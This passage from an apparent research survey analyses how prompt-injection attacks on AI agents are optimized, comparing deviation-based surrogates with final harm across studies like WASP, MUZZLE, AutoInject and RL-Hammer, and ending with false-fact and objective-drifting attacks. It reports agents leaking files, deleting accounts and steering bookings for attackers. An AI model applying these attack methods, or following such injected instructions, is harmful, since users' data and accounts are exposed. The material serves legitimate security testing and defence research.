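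### Versions of the surrogate

To measure d(x) directly, a tester has to run the agent many times and check its actions. Searches usually score something easier:

| What the tester scores | Where the score comes from | How it can mislead in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an affirmative sentence | The model's token probabilities | The agent says it will search the files, then doesn't |
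| Probability of the exact first tool call | The model's token probabilities | The agent searches with different words that would also find the file, and gets no credit |
| A judge's rating of the first response | One response from the agent and one from the judge | The agent shows interest in the request and gets a high rating, but never searches |

UDora targets the tool's name within the agent's reasoning, which is an intermediate target between a sentence and a tool call. All of these scores depend on what the agent writes soon after exposure, so they can miss an injection that takes effect a few actions later. This matters in practice because Qwen3-8B without reasoning usually complied later than its first action.

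When Hofer and colleagues used GCG with each target on Qwen3-4B, the affirmative sentence led to final harm in about 13% of runs and the exact call in about 5%. The shares of task pairs breached at least once were closer, at about 35% and 30%, so the sentence seems to have produced more reliable injections without reaching many more tasks. The exact call is nearer to the harm, because it is an action and the sentence only announces one, but a nearer target can be worse if it is harder to optimize.

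### The argument for the surrogate

The case for optimizing deviation starts from its closeness to the injection. Only a little reasoning and one choice of action may separate reading the email from searching the files, so there is less random variation to obscure the effect of a rewording. Suppose the agent starts the search in 60% of runs. It must then pick the right file, read it, draft the message and send it, and each of these goes the attacker's way 80% of the time. The final harm occurs in

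$$0.6 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.25$$

or about 25% of runs. If a rewording raises the deviation rate to 70% and changes nothing else, the harm rises to about 29%. To detect the improvement with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 356 runs of each version when counting deviations and about 1,830 when counting harms.

Deviation is also quick to score. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer et al., 2026) describes an automated system for attacking web agents, which operate websites through a browser. The system saves the model's input from the moment the planted text first appears, substitutes each candidate injection in turn, and asks the model for a single response to each. In one successful search, optimizing the text took about two minutes out of fifteen, while running the agent and preparing the websites took more than ten.

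The last premise is that the harm usually requires a deviation. An agent that never takes an action for the attacker won't send the attacker a file. There are exceptions, because some harms involve no visible deviation. Where the premise holds, the rate of final harm is a product:

$$J(x) = d(x) \times \kappa(x)$$

Here κ(x) is the completion rate.

These premises don't yet show that a higher deviation rate means more harm, because κ also depends on x. If every injection had the same completion rate, ranking injections by deviation would rank them correctly by harm. A weaker condition is enough for any two injections A and B. A causes more harm than B exactly when

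$$\frac{d(A)}{d(B)} > \frac{\kappa(B)}{\kappa(A)}$$

so A's advantage in deviation has to outweigh any disadvantage in completion.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose string A makes the agent search the files in 80% of runs, but only 10% of those runs end with the file leaving the account. String B makes the agent search in 30% of runs, and 60% of those runs end with the file leaving. A therefore causes harm in 8% of runs and B in 18%. This could happen if A makes a search seem urgent but doesn't make clear what to do with the results, while B describes the whole task, so the agent complies less often but is more likely to finish when it does.

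More data on deviations won't correct the mistake. After 20 runs of each, A will have about 16 deviations and B about 6, and after 1,000 runs the tester will be even more confident in the wrong answer. The tester could tell the two apart with about 177 runs of each by counting harms instead.

The risk is greatest late in a search. Early on, one candidate may deviate in 0.1% of runs and another in 10%, and this hundredfold difference will usually outweigh any difference in completion. Once a candidate deviates in 80% of runs, raising that rate further can multiply the harm by at most 1.25. If only 10% of its deviating runs complete the attack, raising the completion rate could multiply the harm by up to ten, but the search doesn't select for this because the surrogate measures only deviation.

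A rewording can lower the completion rate and still increase harm. Suppose an injection causes a deviation in 50% of runs and the agent completes the attack in 60% of those, for 30% harm. A rewording keeps all those successes and adds deviations in another 30% of runs, but the agent completes the attack in only 10% of the added runs. The completion rate falls to about 41%, while harm rises to 33%. The surrogate fails when a change that produces more deviations prevents more completions than it adds.

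The tester can reduce this problem by using deviation only to shortlist candidates and then choosing among them by final harm. Syros and colleagues' system works roughly this way. It marks a text as promising if the model's next response departs from the user's task, and then tests the text in a full run. The shortlisting rule must be lenient, because testing string B with a single query would reject it 70% of the time. Passing any string that causes at least one deviation in five queries would keep string B 83% of the time.

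Another precaution is to choose goals that need only one action, so that deviating and doing harm are nearly the same event. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in a white-box test of their defence, keeping only AgentDojo cases where a single tool call achieves the attacker's goal. This makes the surrogate safer to use, but the results provide little evidence about delayed harms.

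Injected goals are harder to complete when they take more steps. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple injection that sent a web agent on a detour, with 50 runs per setting. The injection succeeded less often when the detour took several steps than when it took one. The study counted partly completed detours as failures, so the result doesn't show whether the agents refused more often at the start or gave up on the way.

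### A judge of the first response

Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP offers a direct test of the surrogate, because they compared the judge's verdicts on first responses with AgentDojo's check of the final state. The judge, GPT-5 mini, missed no successful attack on either target model. Its predictions of success were much less reliable:

| Target model | Successful attacks the judge caught (recall) | Predicted successes that were real (precision) | Verdicts that were correct (accuracy) |
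|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 29.4% | 85.9% |

The perfect recall on Qwen3-4B means little, because a judge that approved everything would have had the same recall and nearly the same precision. The figures imply that the judge predicted success in about 98% of cases, while about 51% succeeded. On GPT-5, it predicted success in about 20% of cases, and about 6% succeeded. The judge was more useful on GPT-5 despite its lower precision there, because an injection it approved was about five times as likely to work as an average one.

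The published figures don't separate two causes of the low precision. Some attacks began as the judge said but failed later. In other cases, the judge may have misread the response, for example by overlooking a wrong argument in a tool call. A precision of 52% could mean that every approved response was a real deviation and 52% of those attacks succeeded, or that only 60% were real deviations and 87% of those succeeded. Better judging would help only in the second case.

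Many of the false alarms follow from the judge's instructions to give high scores for partial progress and clear intent. An agent that takes the first of three required actions should score 9 or 10. The judge is also told not to penalize an agent for seeking confirmation if the agent seems willing to act. This rule may have produced some of the false alarms on GPT-5, which often responded to injections with questions.

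Hofer and colleagues chose this scoring because it gives the search more information than a yes-or-no check of the final state. But their search stops once an injection's average score passes a threshold. With a judge that gives this much credit for starting the attack, the search can stop at an injection that reliably starts it but rarely finishes it.

### WASP

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured deviation and final harm separately for web agents. Its tests used working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, with injections placed only where an ordinary user could write, such as in posts and issue reports. The 21 attacker goals included deleting a project and changing the email address on an account. Each goal was combined with two user tasks and two kinds of injection, giving 84 cases. A GPT-4o-based judge used each agent's reasoning and actions to decide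 whether the agent had deviated from the user's task, and a fixed rule checked the site's final state for the harm.

Depending on the model, the surrounding software and the defence, agents deviated in 16.7% to 85.7% of cases and completed the attack in 0% to 16.7%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both, and about a fifth of its deviations led to a completed attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet deviated in 53.6% of cases and completed the attack in 3.6%, so about one in fifteen of its deviations led to a completed attack.

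To see what happened in between, the team labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the runs, the agent's first action after seeing the injection served the attacker. The agent sometimes went back to the user's task, but it often got lost and clicked on irrelevant parts of the page, even when its reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and argue that agents' limited abilities held back the attacks more than weak injections did.

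A low completion rate alone wouldn't invalidate the surrogate, because the ranking of injections is still correct if they all complete equally rarely. The comparison of the two kinds of injection is a better test. One kind stated the attacker's goal openly on the page. The other asked the agent to follow a link and put the goal in the link's address, so the agent might click before it had taken in the goal. The goals and user tasks were the same for both, with 42 cases each:

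| Agent | Goal on the page: deviation | Goal on the page: harm | Goal in the link: deviation | Goal in the link: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.8% | 23.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 7.1% | 85.7% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | 7.1% | 81.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.8% | 0% | 61.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.6% | 0% | 40.5% | 4.8% |

The link caused more deviations than the open statement in all five agents. But it caused less harm in o1 and the two Claude models, the same kind of reversal as with strings A and B. A tester optimizing for deviation against o1 would have chosen the link, which had a completion rate of about 10%, over the open statement, which had a rate of about 32%. Against the two GPT-4o models, the tester would have chosen the more harmful injection.

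The harm counts are small, and for o1 the difference between four cases and ten could be chance. Across o1 and the Claude models together, the link caused 111 deviations and 6 harms in 126 cases, and the open statement caused 55 deviations and 16 harms. These combined counts are better evidence of a real reversal, although grouping the three agents after seeing their results makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

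Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the Claude agents, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen the whole address and so missed the rest of the instruction. This can't explain o1's result, because o1 received the pages as text. Still, the explanation shows how an injection can often get an agent to click but rarely get it to complete the steps that must follow.

### Whether the gap has held

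On the original WASP attacks, the newest models leave almost no gap to measure. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, a paper they updated in 2026, tested more recent models:

| Model | Deviation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama and GPT-4o still deviated far more often than they did harm. GPT-5 never deviated, and Gemini 3 Pro deviated in one of 84 cases and did harm in one. Evtimov and colleagues had warned that hijacking might become more effective as agents improved, but on these attacks the most capable models were safer because they rarely or never deviated. The attacks are public and written by hand, so this result is weak evidence of how the same models would respond to attacks found by a search that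 targets them.

The original attacks were also weak in other 2026 tests. In one setting reported in *Prismata* (2026), WASP's openly stated attack succeeded only once without the paper's proposed defence. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original attacks no longer work on recent models and had to be strengthened to reach a success rate of about 17% against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.

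Attacks that adapt to the agent can still cause the final harm. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records whether a web agent clicks on a planted button or link and, separately, whether the attacker's goal is met in the final state of the site. This distinguishes agents that never respond from those that respond but don't finish. Its search refines attacks using the results of earlier runs, starting with the attacks that nearly worked. Across eight agents, the search completed the attacker's goal in 20.4% of runs, compared with 15.2% for a version that didn't adapt. Both averages include attacks added to the user's own request as well as material planted on web pages.

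The surrogate is less useful when deviations are as rare as they were for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on WASP, because a yes-or-no count of deviations will be zero for most injections, just as a count of harms would be. The tester then needs a graded score, such as a token probability or a judge's rating, to distinguish between failed injections.

MUZZLE appears to close the gap, but Syros and colleagues tested it only on goals for which they had already confirmed a complete attack. They report that its attacks achieved the full goal in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%), compared with 6 of 30 (20%) for WASP's fixed wording, with ten runs on each of three sites. These results show that an attack can work reliably once a search has found it, but they don't measure how often a search finds one.

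The results for all the goals Syros and colleagues tried against GPT-4o are more modest. They ran five searches for each of 11 goals. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 searches and completed it in 18. Each search could include several attempts, so these aren't success rates for single runs. Completion also depended heavily on the goal. The agent started giving away the user's password in four searches and finished in all of them. It also started adding a webhook, which would have let the attacker monitor a code repository, in four searches, but it never finished. Syros and colleagues attribute this to the long form the agent had to fill in.

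Changing the model or the software around it also changed how often deviations led to harm. Each row covers 15 searches:

| Site | Model and agent software | Adopted the goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | GPT-4o, BrowserUse | 12 | 7 |
| Forum | GPT-4.1, BrowserUse | 10 | 10 |
| Forum | Qwen3-VL-32B, BrowserUse | 9 | 9 |
| Code repository | GPT-4o, BrowserUse | 11 | 3 |
| Code repository | GPT-4o, Agent-E | 9 | 7 |

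GPT-4o deviated slightly more often than GPT-4.1 on the forum but completed fewer attacks. Syros and colleagues observed that GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through an attack, especially before irreversible actions such as deleting an account. Evtimov and colleagues described attacks that failed because the agent got confused, and a better model may complete those. Reconsidering before a deletion is instead a kind of resistance that developers could strengthen.

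Agent-E splits the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner receives only each step's success or failure, so it can't detect that the browser component has started following the attacker's instructions. BrowserUse keeps reasoning and action in one loop, and GPT-4o sometimes recovered in that setup. The exact rates are uncertain with 15 searches per row, but the results in the table are good reason not to assume that one agent's completion rate applies to another.

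### Counting every deviation as a breach

A defender may reply that the completion rate doesn't matter, because an agent has already failed once it starts following injected instructions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. In their tests on WASP, they count an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal isn't met, and describe this as erring on the side of caution. By that measure, attacks on their undefended agents succeeded in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. No attacks succeeded against agents with their defence, which hides untrusted text from the model that plans the actions.

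This is a sensible standard for a defence that aims to prevent all deviations. If the harm requires a deviation, the deviation rate is an upper limit on how often the tested attacks cause harm. A defender who relies on a low completion rate instead is assuming that the agent will keep making mistakes or abandoning attacks partway through. That assumption would have looked safe for GPT-4o on the code repository with BrowserUse, but much less safe after a switch to Agent-E.

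An incomplete attack can also do damage. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on single-agent and multi-agent web systems, includes an attack meant to upload the user's session data to the attacker's server. The strict success rate counts only uploads that exactly match the real data, while an inclusive rate also counts uploads of other files, which might still contain private information. In the running example, an agent that sends the wrong confidential file has not achieved the attacker's goal, but it has still leaked one of the user's files.

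Counting deviations is a misleading way to estimate how much harm a defence prevents. Evtimov and colleagues tested o1 with its standing instructions in either a system message or a developer message, which the model can treat differently. Moving the instructions to the developer message cut deviations by about a third, from 85.7% to 58.3%, but harm fell only from 16.7% to 15.5%, a difference of one case in 84. The count can also underestimate the harm prevented, since a defence such as CausalArmor can stop the harm without preventing any file searches.

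The defender's choice of test attacks also matters. If the defender selects injections by deviation rate, string A will make the shortlist and string B may not. If B is left out, a final test that counts harm would show a success rate of 8%, even though B would have succeeded in 18% of runs.

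## Partial credit and learned reward signals

A search can also keep the final harm in its objective and add another signal for the many runs in which no harm occurs. Several reinforcement learning attacks do this because their attacker models would otherwise learn nothing from most runs.

### When every run scores the same

AutoInject and RL-Hammer both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method described earlier that compares each injection's reward with the average for a group written for the same task. An injection with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

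$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of eight injections succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. With a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. AutoInject's budget of 260 runs allows 32 groups of eight, and at that rate about two or three would contain a success. With a success rate of 0.1%, there is a 77% chance that all 32 groups would contain only failures.

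In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model with plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist injections, and the average reward stayed near zero. They found that occasional successes helped little, because the attacker model overfitted to the few texts that had worked and stopped trying others. Their method, PISmith, encourages variety when the texts become too similar and gives rare successes extra weight. It needs only the final result of each attempt. But the extra weight multiplies the advantage of a success, so it has no effect in a group where every injection failed.

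### AutoInject's comparison of texts

AutoInject adds a signal that can differ between injections even when they all fail. For each new suffix, a feedback model (GPT-4o mini in most of the tests) reads the new suffix and the best one so far, and judges which is more likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues take the probability that it gives to the new suffix as a score, C. The whole reward is

$$R = 0.7H + 0.3U + wC$$

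Here H is 1 if AgentDojo's check finds the final harm, and U is 1 if the agent also completes the user's task. The weight w is 0.8 for the first tenth of the budget and falls in stages to 0.1 for the second half.

The feedback model receives both suffixes, the user's task, and the attacker's goal, but nothing from the agent's run. If one suffix gets the agent as far as reading the confidential file and the agent ignores the other, the model may still rank the ignored suffix higher, because its ranking relies only on general patterns in effective attacks. H depends on the later steps, but it is zero for both suffixes.

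At first, a failed attack can outscore a successful one. A failed suffix with C = 0.9 that leaves the user's task intact scores 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02, while a successful suffix with C = 0.2 that disrupts the task scores 0.7 + 0.16 = 0.86. In the second half of the budget, the failed suffix would score 0.39 and the successful one 0.72.

Lowering w has less effect than you would expect from these numbers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight suffixes in a group fail and U is the same for all of them, their rewards differ only in wC. The w then cancels out, so the comparison alone determines the direction of the update, whether w is 0.8 or 0.1. U can also separate failed suffixes that would otherwise tie, but this is unhelpful because a suffix that the agent ignores usually leaves the user's task intact, and so earns 0.3 more than one that distracts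 the agent without completing the attack.

Chen and colleagues measured these attack success rates, all counting final harm:

| Target | Best fixed template | Random search with the same reward | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.1% | Not reported | 21.9% |

The comparison with templates favours AutoInject, which can try up to 260 suffixes per case. Random search is a fairer comparison because it has the same budget. It also uses the same reward, so AutoInject's lead over it comes from training the attacker model, not from the reward. The Meta-SecAlign result is based on 32 cases. AutoInject succeeded in seven of them and the best template in one.

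To measure what the comparison contributes, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested it on the 144 banking cases:

| Version | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker model | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The comparison added 11.6 percentage points on GPT-5 nano but only 2.6 on GPT-4.1 nano, where successes were common enough to learn from directly. This difference would be expected if the comparison mainly helps by breaking ties between failures. The 95% confidence intervals for the two GPT-5 nano rates overlap (29% to 45% and 19% to 33%), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues don't break the results down by the number of steps before the harm, so the comparison may help less with late harms than these averages suggest.

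### RL-Hammer's weaker target

RL-Hammer gets its extra signal from a second model that is easier to attack. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, had found that plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against models with defences. Training on the easy model first and then switching to a harder one didn't work either. But partway through training on the easy model, the attacker model sometimes found an approach that also worked on the harder one. They therefore tried every injection on both and used this reward:

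| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Succeeds on both models | 1 |
| Succeeds only on the harder model | α |
| Succeeds only on the easier model | 1 − α |
| Fails on both | 0 |

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. As long as the harder model resists every attack, the rewards within a group differ only because of results on the easier model, so those results determine the whole update. RL-Hammer assumes that some of what works on the easier model will eventually work on the harder one.

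On InjecAgent, an attacker model trained only on Llama 3.1 8B never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both models succeeded in 98% of cases. With GPT-5 mini as an additional training target, the success rate against GPT-5 was 72%. These tests check for one intended tool call with the right arguments, so they involve little delay between deviation and harm.

On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-4o in 51% of cases and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26%, compared with 21% and 12% for the best template. Wen and colleagues also gave the agents the attacker's goals as direct user requests. GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, so many of the remaining failures probably reflect the agents' limited abilities. A better reward signal could therefore have added little for GPT-4o.

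Chen and colleagues object that RL-Hammer has to put a weaker model into the target's environment, which attackers rarely have the access to do. The objection is strong for an outsider attacking a particular company's product. It is weaker for an outsider who builds a substitute with an invented mailbox, since Llama 3.1 8B is free to download, and it doesn't apply to a developer testing its own agent. AutoInject also needs to know whether each attempt succeeded, and an outsider may not be able to observe this 260 times without being noticed.

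Yin and colleagues object for a different reason, that an undefended model and a well-defended one may reward different kinds of text. They found RL-Hammer less effective on hard benchmarks than their own method, PISmith, and suggest this mismatch as a possible reason. Their main tests used planted text in question-answering and document tasks. RL-Hammer is still used to test new defences. In 2026, Shilov and colleagues trained RL-Hammer attackers against Llama 3.3 70B, again with Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target.

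The signals that researchers add to the final result, or use in its place, differ in how much of the attack they observe:

| Signal | What it observes | What it can miss in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject's comparison | Two strings, the user's task and the attacker's goal | Everything the agent does |
| RL-Hammer's second target | The result of the attack on a weaker model | Where the stronger model stopped |
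| TAP's judge | The agent's first response | Everything after the file search |
| OpenAI's simulated traces | The agent's reasoning and actions throughout the run | Differences between the simulation and the real agent |

### When partial credit is safe

Wen and colleagues also tried an extra reward for injections in the right format, whether or not the attack worked. The attacker model soon learned to produce the format and neglected the attack, even when the extra reward had little weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so the weight cancels out whenever every attack in a group fails. This may explain why a small weight didn't help.

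Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on their paper, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for riding toward a goal but lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. The remedy is to assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s and to pay the learner for changes in it:

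$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Riding away from the goal now loses as much reward as riding toward it gains, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

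The reason is visible in the total over a run of T steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, the bonus totals −Φ(s₀), whatever happened in between. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the order of all policies, not just the best one. For a tester, the bonus therefore adds the same constant to every injection's average score and doesn't change their ranking.

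In the running example, suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 0 before the agent opens the mail, 0.05 at exposure, 0.20 after the file search and 0.60 once the agent has read the right file. An agent that reads that file and then returns to the summary earns bonuses of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, then loses 0.60 when the run ends, for a total of zero. An agent that sends the file also gets a bonus total of zero, plus 1 for the harm. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation, makes the same point about runs that end in death and runs that reach the goal. Their shaping totals are equal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them.

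The shared start has to come before the agent reads the injection. If the starting potential depended on the injected text, the constant would differ between candidates, and the most promising-looking ones would lose the most. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the final potential must be zero, using an example with two endings. One is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. A learner that keeps the final potential will choose the worthless ending.

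Ordinary partial credit breaks the second condition, because the agent's progress still counts when the run ends in failure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs score best, and that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer runs. Consider strings A and B again. A makes the agent search the files in 80% of runs and causes harm in 8%, while B does so in 30% and 18%. If the tester adds a bonus b for the search, the average scores are

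$$0.08 + 0.8b \quad \text{for A and} \quad 0.18 + 0.3b \quad \text{for B}$$

A scores higher whenever b is greater than 0.2. A tester who awards half a point for the search is therefore no longer looking for the most harmful injection.

A one-shot learner such as AutoInject's receives one number for each finished suffix. A potential-based bonus adds the same constant, on average, to every suffix's reward, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. A partial-credit total that does change the ranking of suffixes also changes the objective. That may still be worthwhile early on, when the true objective gives no direction, but the tester should check the resulting injections by final harm alone.

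### Advantage estimates

The potentials in the example become useful if the tester keeps each step's payment separate instead of adding them up. This requires a learner that can respond to individual steps. A tester with white-box access has one in the gradient formula for the final harm, which contains a separate term for each of the agent's outputs. The basic formula multiplies every term by the same H. The tester can replace H with the advantage of that step:

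$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=e+1}^{T} \nabla_x \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, x)\, (Q_t - V_t) \right]$$

For the current injection, $V_t$ is the chance of final harm just before the agent chooses its output at step t, and $Q_t$ is the chance just after.

Replacing H with $Q_t$ doesn't change the expected gradient because $Q_t$ is the average of H over everything that can happen after the choice. Subtracting $V_t$ doesn't change it either, because $V_t$ doesn't depend on the choice and the derivatives of the agent's probabilities sum to zero:

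$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(a)\, V_t = V_t\, \nabla_x \sum_a \pi(a) = 0$$

In the run that stopped after reading the right file, the search gets an advantage of 0.15, reading the file gets 0.40 and returning to the summary gets −0.60, if the tools' replies were as expected. The tester would change the text to make the first two actions more likely and the return less likely. With the basic formula, the tester would learn nothing from this run, since H is zero. A milestone bonus would reward the search and the reading but wouldn't penalize the return.

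When a tester computes an advantage, a bad estimate of $V_t$ can make the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it, so the tester can avoid bias by using the real outcome H and subtracting a rough estimate of $V_t$. Errors in $Q_t$ can bias the gradient, which makes searching seem more or less useful than it is. The true values also change whenever the injection changes, so estimates from earlier candidates go out of date.

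Subtracting a baseline helps less when harms are rare. If an attack succeeds half the time, subtracting the average outcome halves the mean square of the reward that multiplies each gradient term, from 0.5 to 0.25. At a success rate of 1%, the mean square falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0099.

A black-box learner can't assign advantages to the agent's steps, but it can replace the final yes-or-no outcome with an estimate, made partway through the run, of the chance of harm. A run that reaches the search scores 0.10 for string A and 0.60 for string B, because those are their completion rates from that point. The average scores are then 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 for A and 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 for B, which match the true rates of harm. For A, this score also has about 1/46 of the variance of the final outcome. The credit is safe because it depends on the injection, whereas a fixed bonus gives A and B the same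 credit for a search.

The completion rates are hard to estimate because measuring them separately for each candidate requires the long runs that the tester hoped to avoid. A model trained on runs from many candidates could instead predict the chance of harm from the agent's context, but any errors that favour some injections over others would bring back the bias.

### Redistributing the final reward

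In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) use return redistribution. They train a neural network on completed runs to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions. They then remove the reward from the end of the run and give each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction. If an action raises the predicted reward from 0.2 to 0.6, it immediately receives 0.4. Potential-based shaping instead leaves the original reward at the end, where it can still be slow to learn from.

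Redistribution keeps each run's total reward the same, so it preserves the optimal policies even if the predictions are poor. With ideal predictions, each step's expected reward is the difference between two successive action values, and the expected future reward after that step is zero. The learner can then judge an action by its immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that learning was much faster on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and that scores improved on Atari games, especially those with long delays.

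For injections, RUDDER would first need some runs that ended in harm. A network trained only on failed injections would learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving no reward to redistribute. RUDDER also keeps each run's total reward the same, so it doesn't help a learner that receives only one total for each injection.

Recent methods for training ordinary agents also assign credit to individual steps. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this credit from the program that checks the final result. A flight-booking checker, for example, might test whether the agent made a booking, stayed within the budget and chose the right route. VICT links each test to the actions that satisfied or violated it, and adjusts the advantages of those actions without changing the final reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 72.8% under plain GRPO to 91.0% on ALFWorld,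 and from 56.8% to 81.7% on WebShop.

*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares steps across runs. When several runs reach the same observation, the method estimates that observation's value from how those runs ended, giving more weight to runs with a similar history. A step earns credit if its run ended better than the comparable ones, and also if the estimated value rose over the next two steps. The method improved success over GRPO by up to 21.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 18.5 on WebShop. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind of credit also favours steps simply for being closer to the end of a successful run.

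Neither method helps when every run in a group fails. VICT makes no adjustment when the ordinary advantage is zero, and Han and colleagues' estimated values are all zero if no run succeeded. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, score each step using the environment's immediate replies, but they multiply the step's original return by this score, so a return of zero stays zero.

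In AgentDojo's Paris hotel task, GPT-4o often carried out one of the two required actions but never both. A method like VICT could identify the action that satisfied each part of the check, but it would make no adjustment because every run scored zero. The tester could award half a point for each part, but that would be partial credit again, and the search might end up with injections that reliably do only the hotel booking.

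Nobody appears to have published a test of RUDDER or these newer methods on injections. They were built for a learner that chooses the steps, but an attacker chooses only the injected text. A tester with white-box access could use their step-level credit in the gradient formula, and testers without that access could use it to find the step at which attacks usually fail. The methods are better suited to training the agent to resist injections, because the agent is then the learner and starting to follow an injection is one of its own actions.

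## Harms that begin without a visible deviation

Deviation rates and partial-credit scores work only if an attack shows some early sign of success, such as the file search in the running example. In other attacks, the agent does only what the user could reasonably have wanted until the harm occurs, and sometimes even the harmful action looks correct.

The formula J = d × κ leaves these attacks out, because it assumes that runs without a deviation never end in harm. Write u(x) for the share of non-deviating runs that do. Then

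$$J(x) = d(x)\,\kappa(x) + (1 - d(x))\,u(x)$$

Suppose an openly stated injection causes a deviation in 30% of runs and the agent completes the attack in 20% of those, so 6% of all runs end in harm. Suppose also that a planted false fact never causes a recognizable deviation but leads to harm in 25% of runs. A tester who ranks injections by deviation rate keeps the first and scores the second zero, even though the second causes harm more often. A defender who treats the deviation rate as an upper limit on harm also overlooks the harm from the false fact.

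The final harm is still a valid objective for these attacks if the test runs long enough for the harm to occur and the final check can recognize it.

### False facts in ordinary decisions

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three caterers and book the best value. The owner of one has edited a public listing to say, falsely, that the cheapest caterer has closed. The agent reads the listing, compares the other two and books the attacker's firm. Each action is part of the assigned task, so a first-deviation objective gives every version of the listing a score of zero, whether or not it changes the booking. A judge reading the agent's response would also see a sensible comparison.

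The tester has to compare the bookings the agent makes with the true listing to those it makes with the false one. If the agent chooses the attacker's firm in 20% of runs with the true listing and 70% with the false one, the false listing raises the rate by 50 percentage points. A single run can't show this effect, because the agent might have chosen that firm anyway.

Defences that look for planted instructions have little to find in a false fact, as with the false recipients that got past AgentSentry.

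Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested something similar on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of attack that unfold over many turns. In "objective drifting", the attacker plants material across several pages to change what the agent is trying to achieve, for example by making a shopping agent care about brand when the user asked for a low price. In "task injection", the attacker adds a separate task and links it to the user's through plausible intermediate actions. These are the success rates for four of the six models:

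| Model | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
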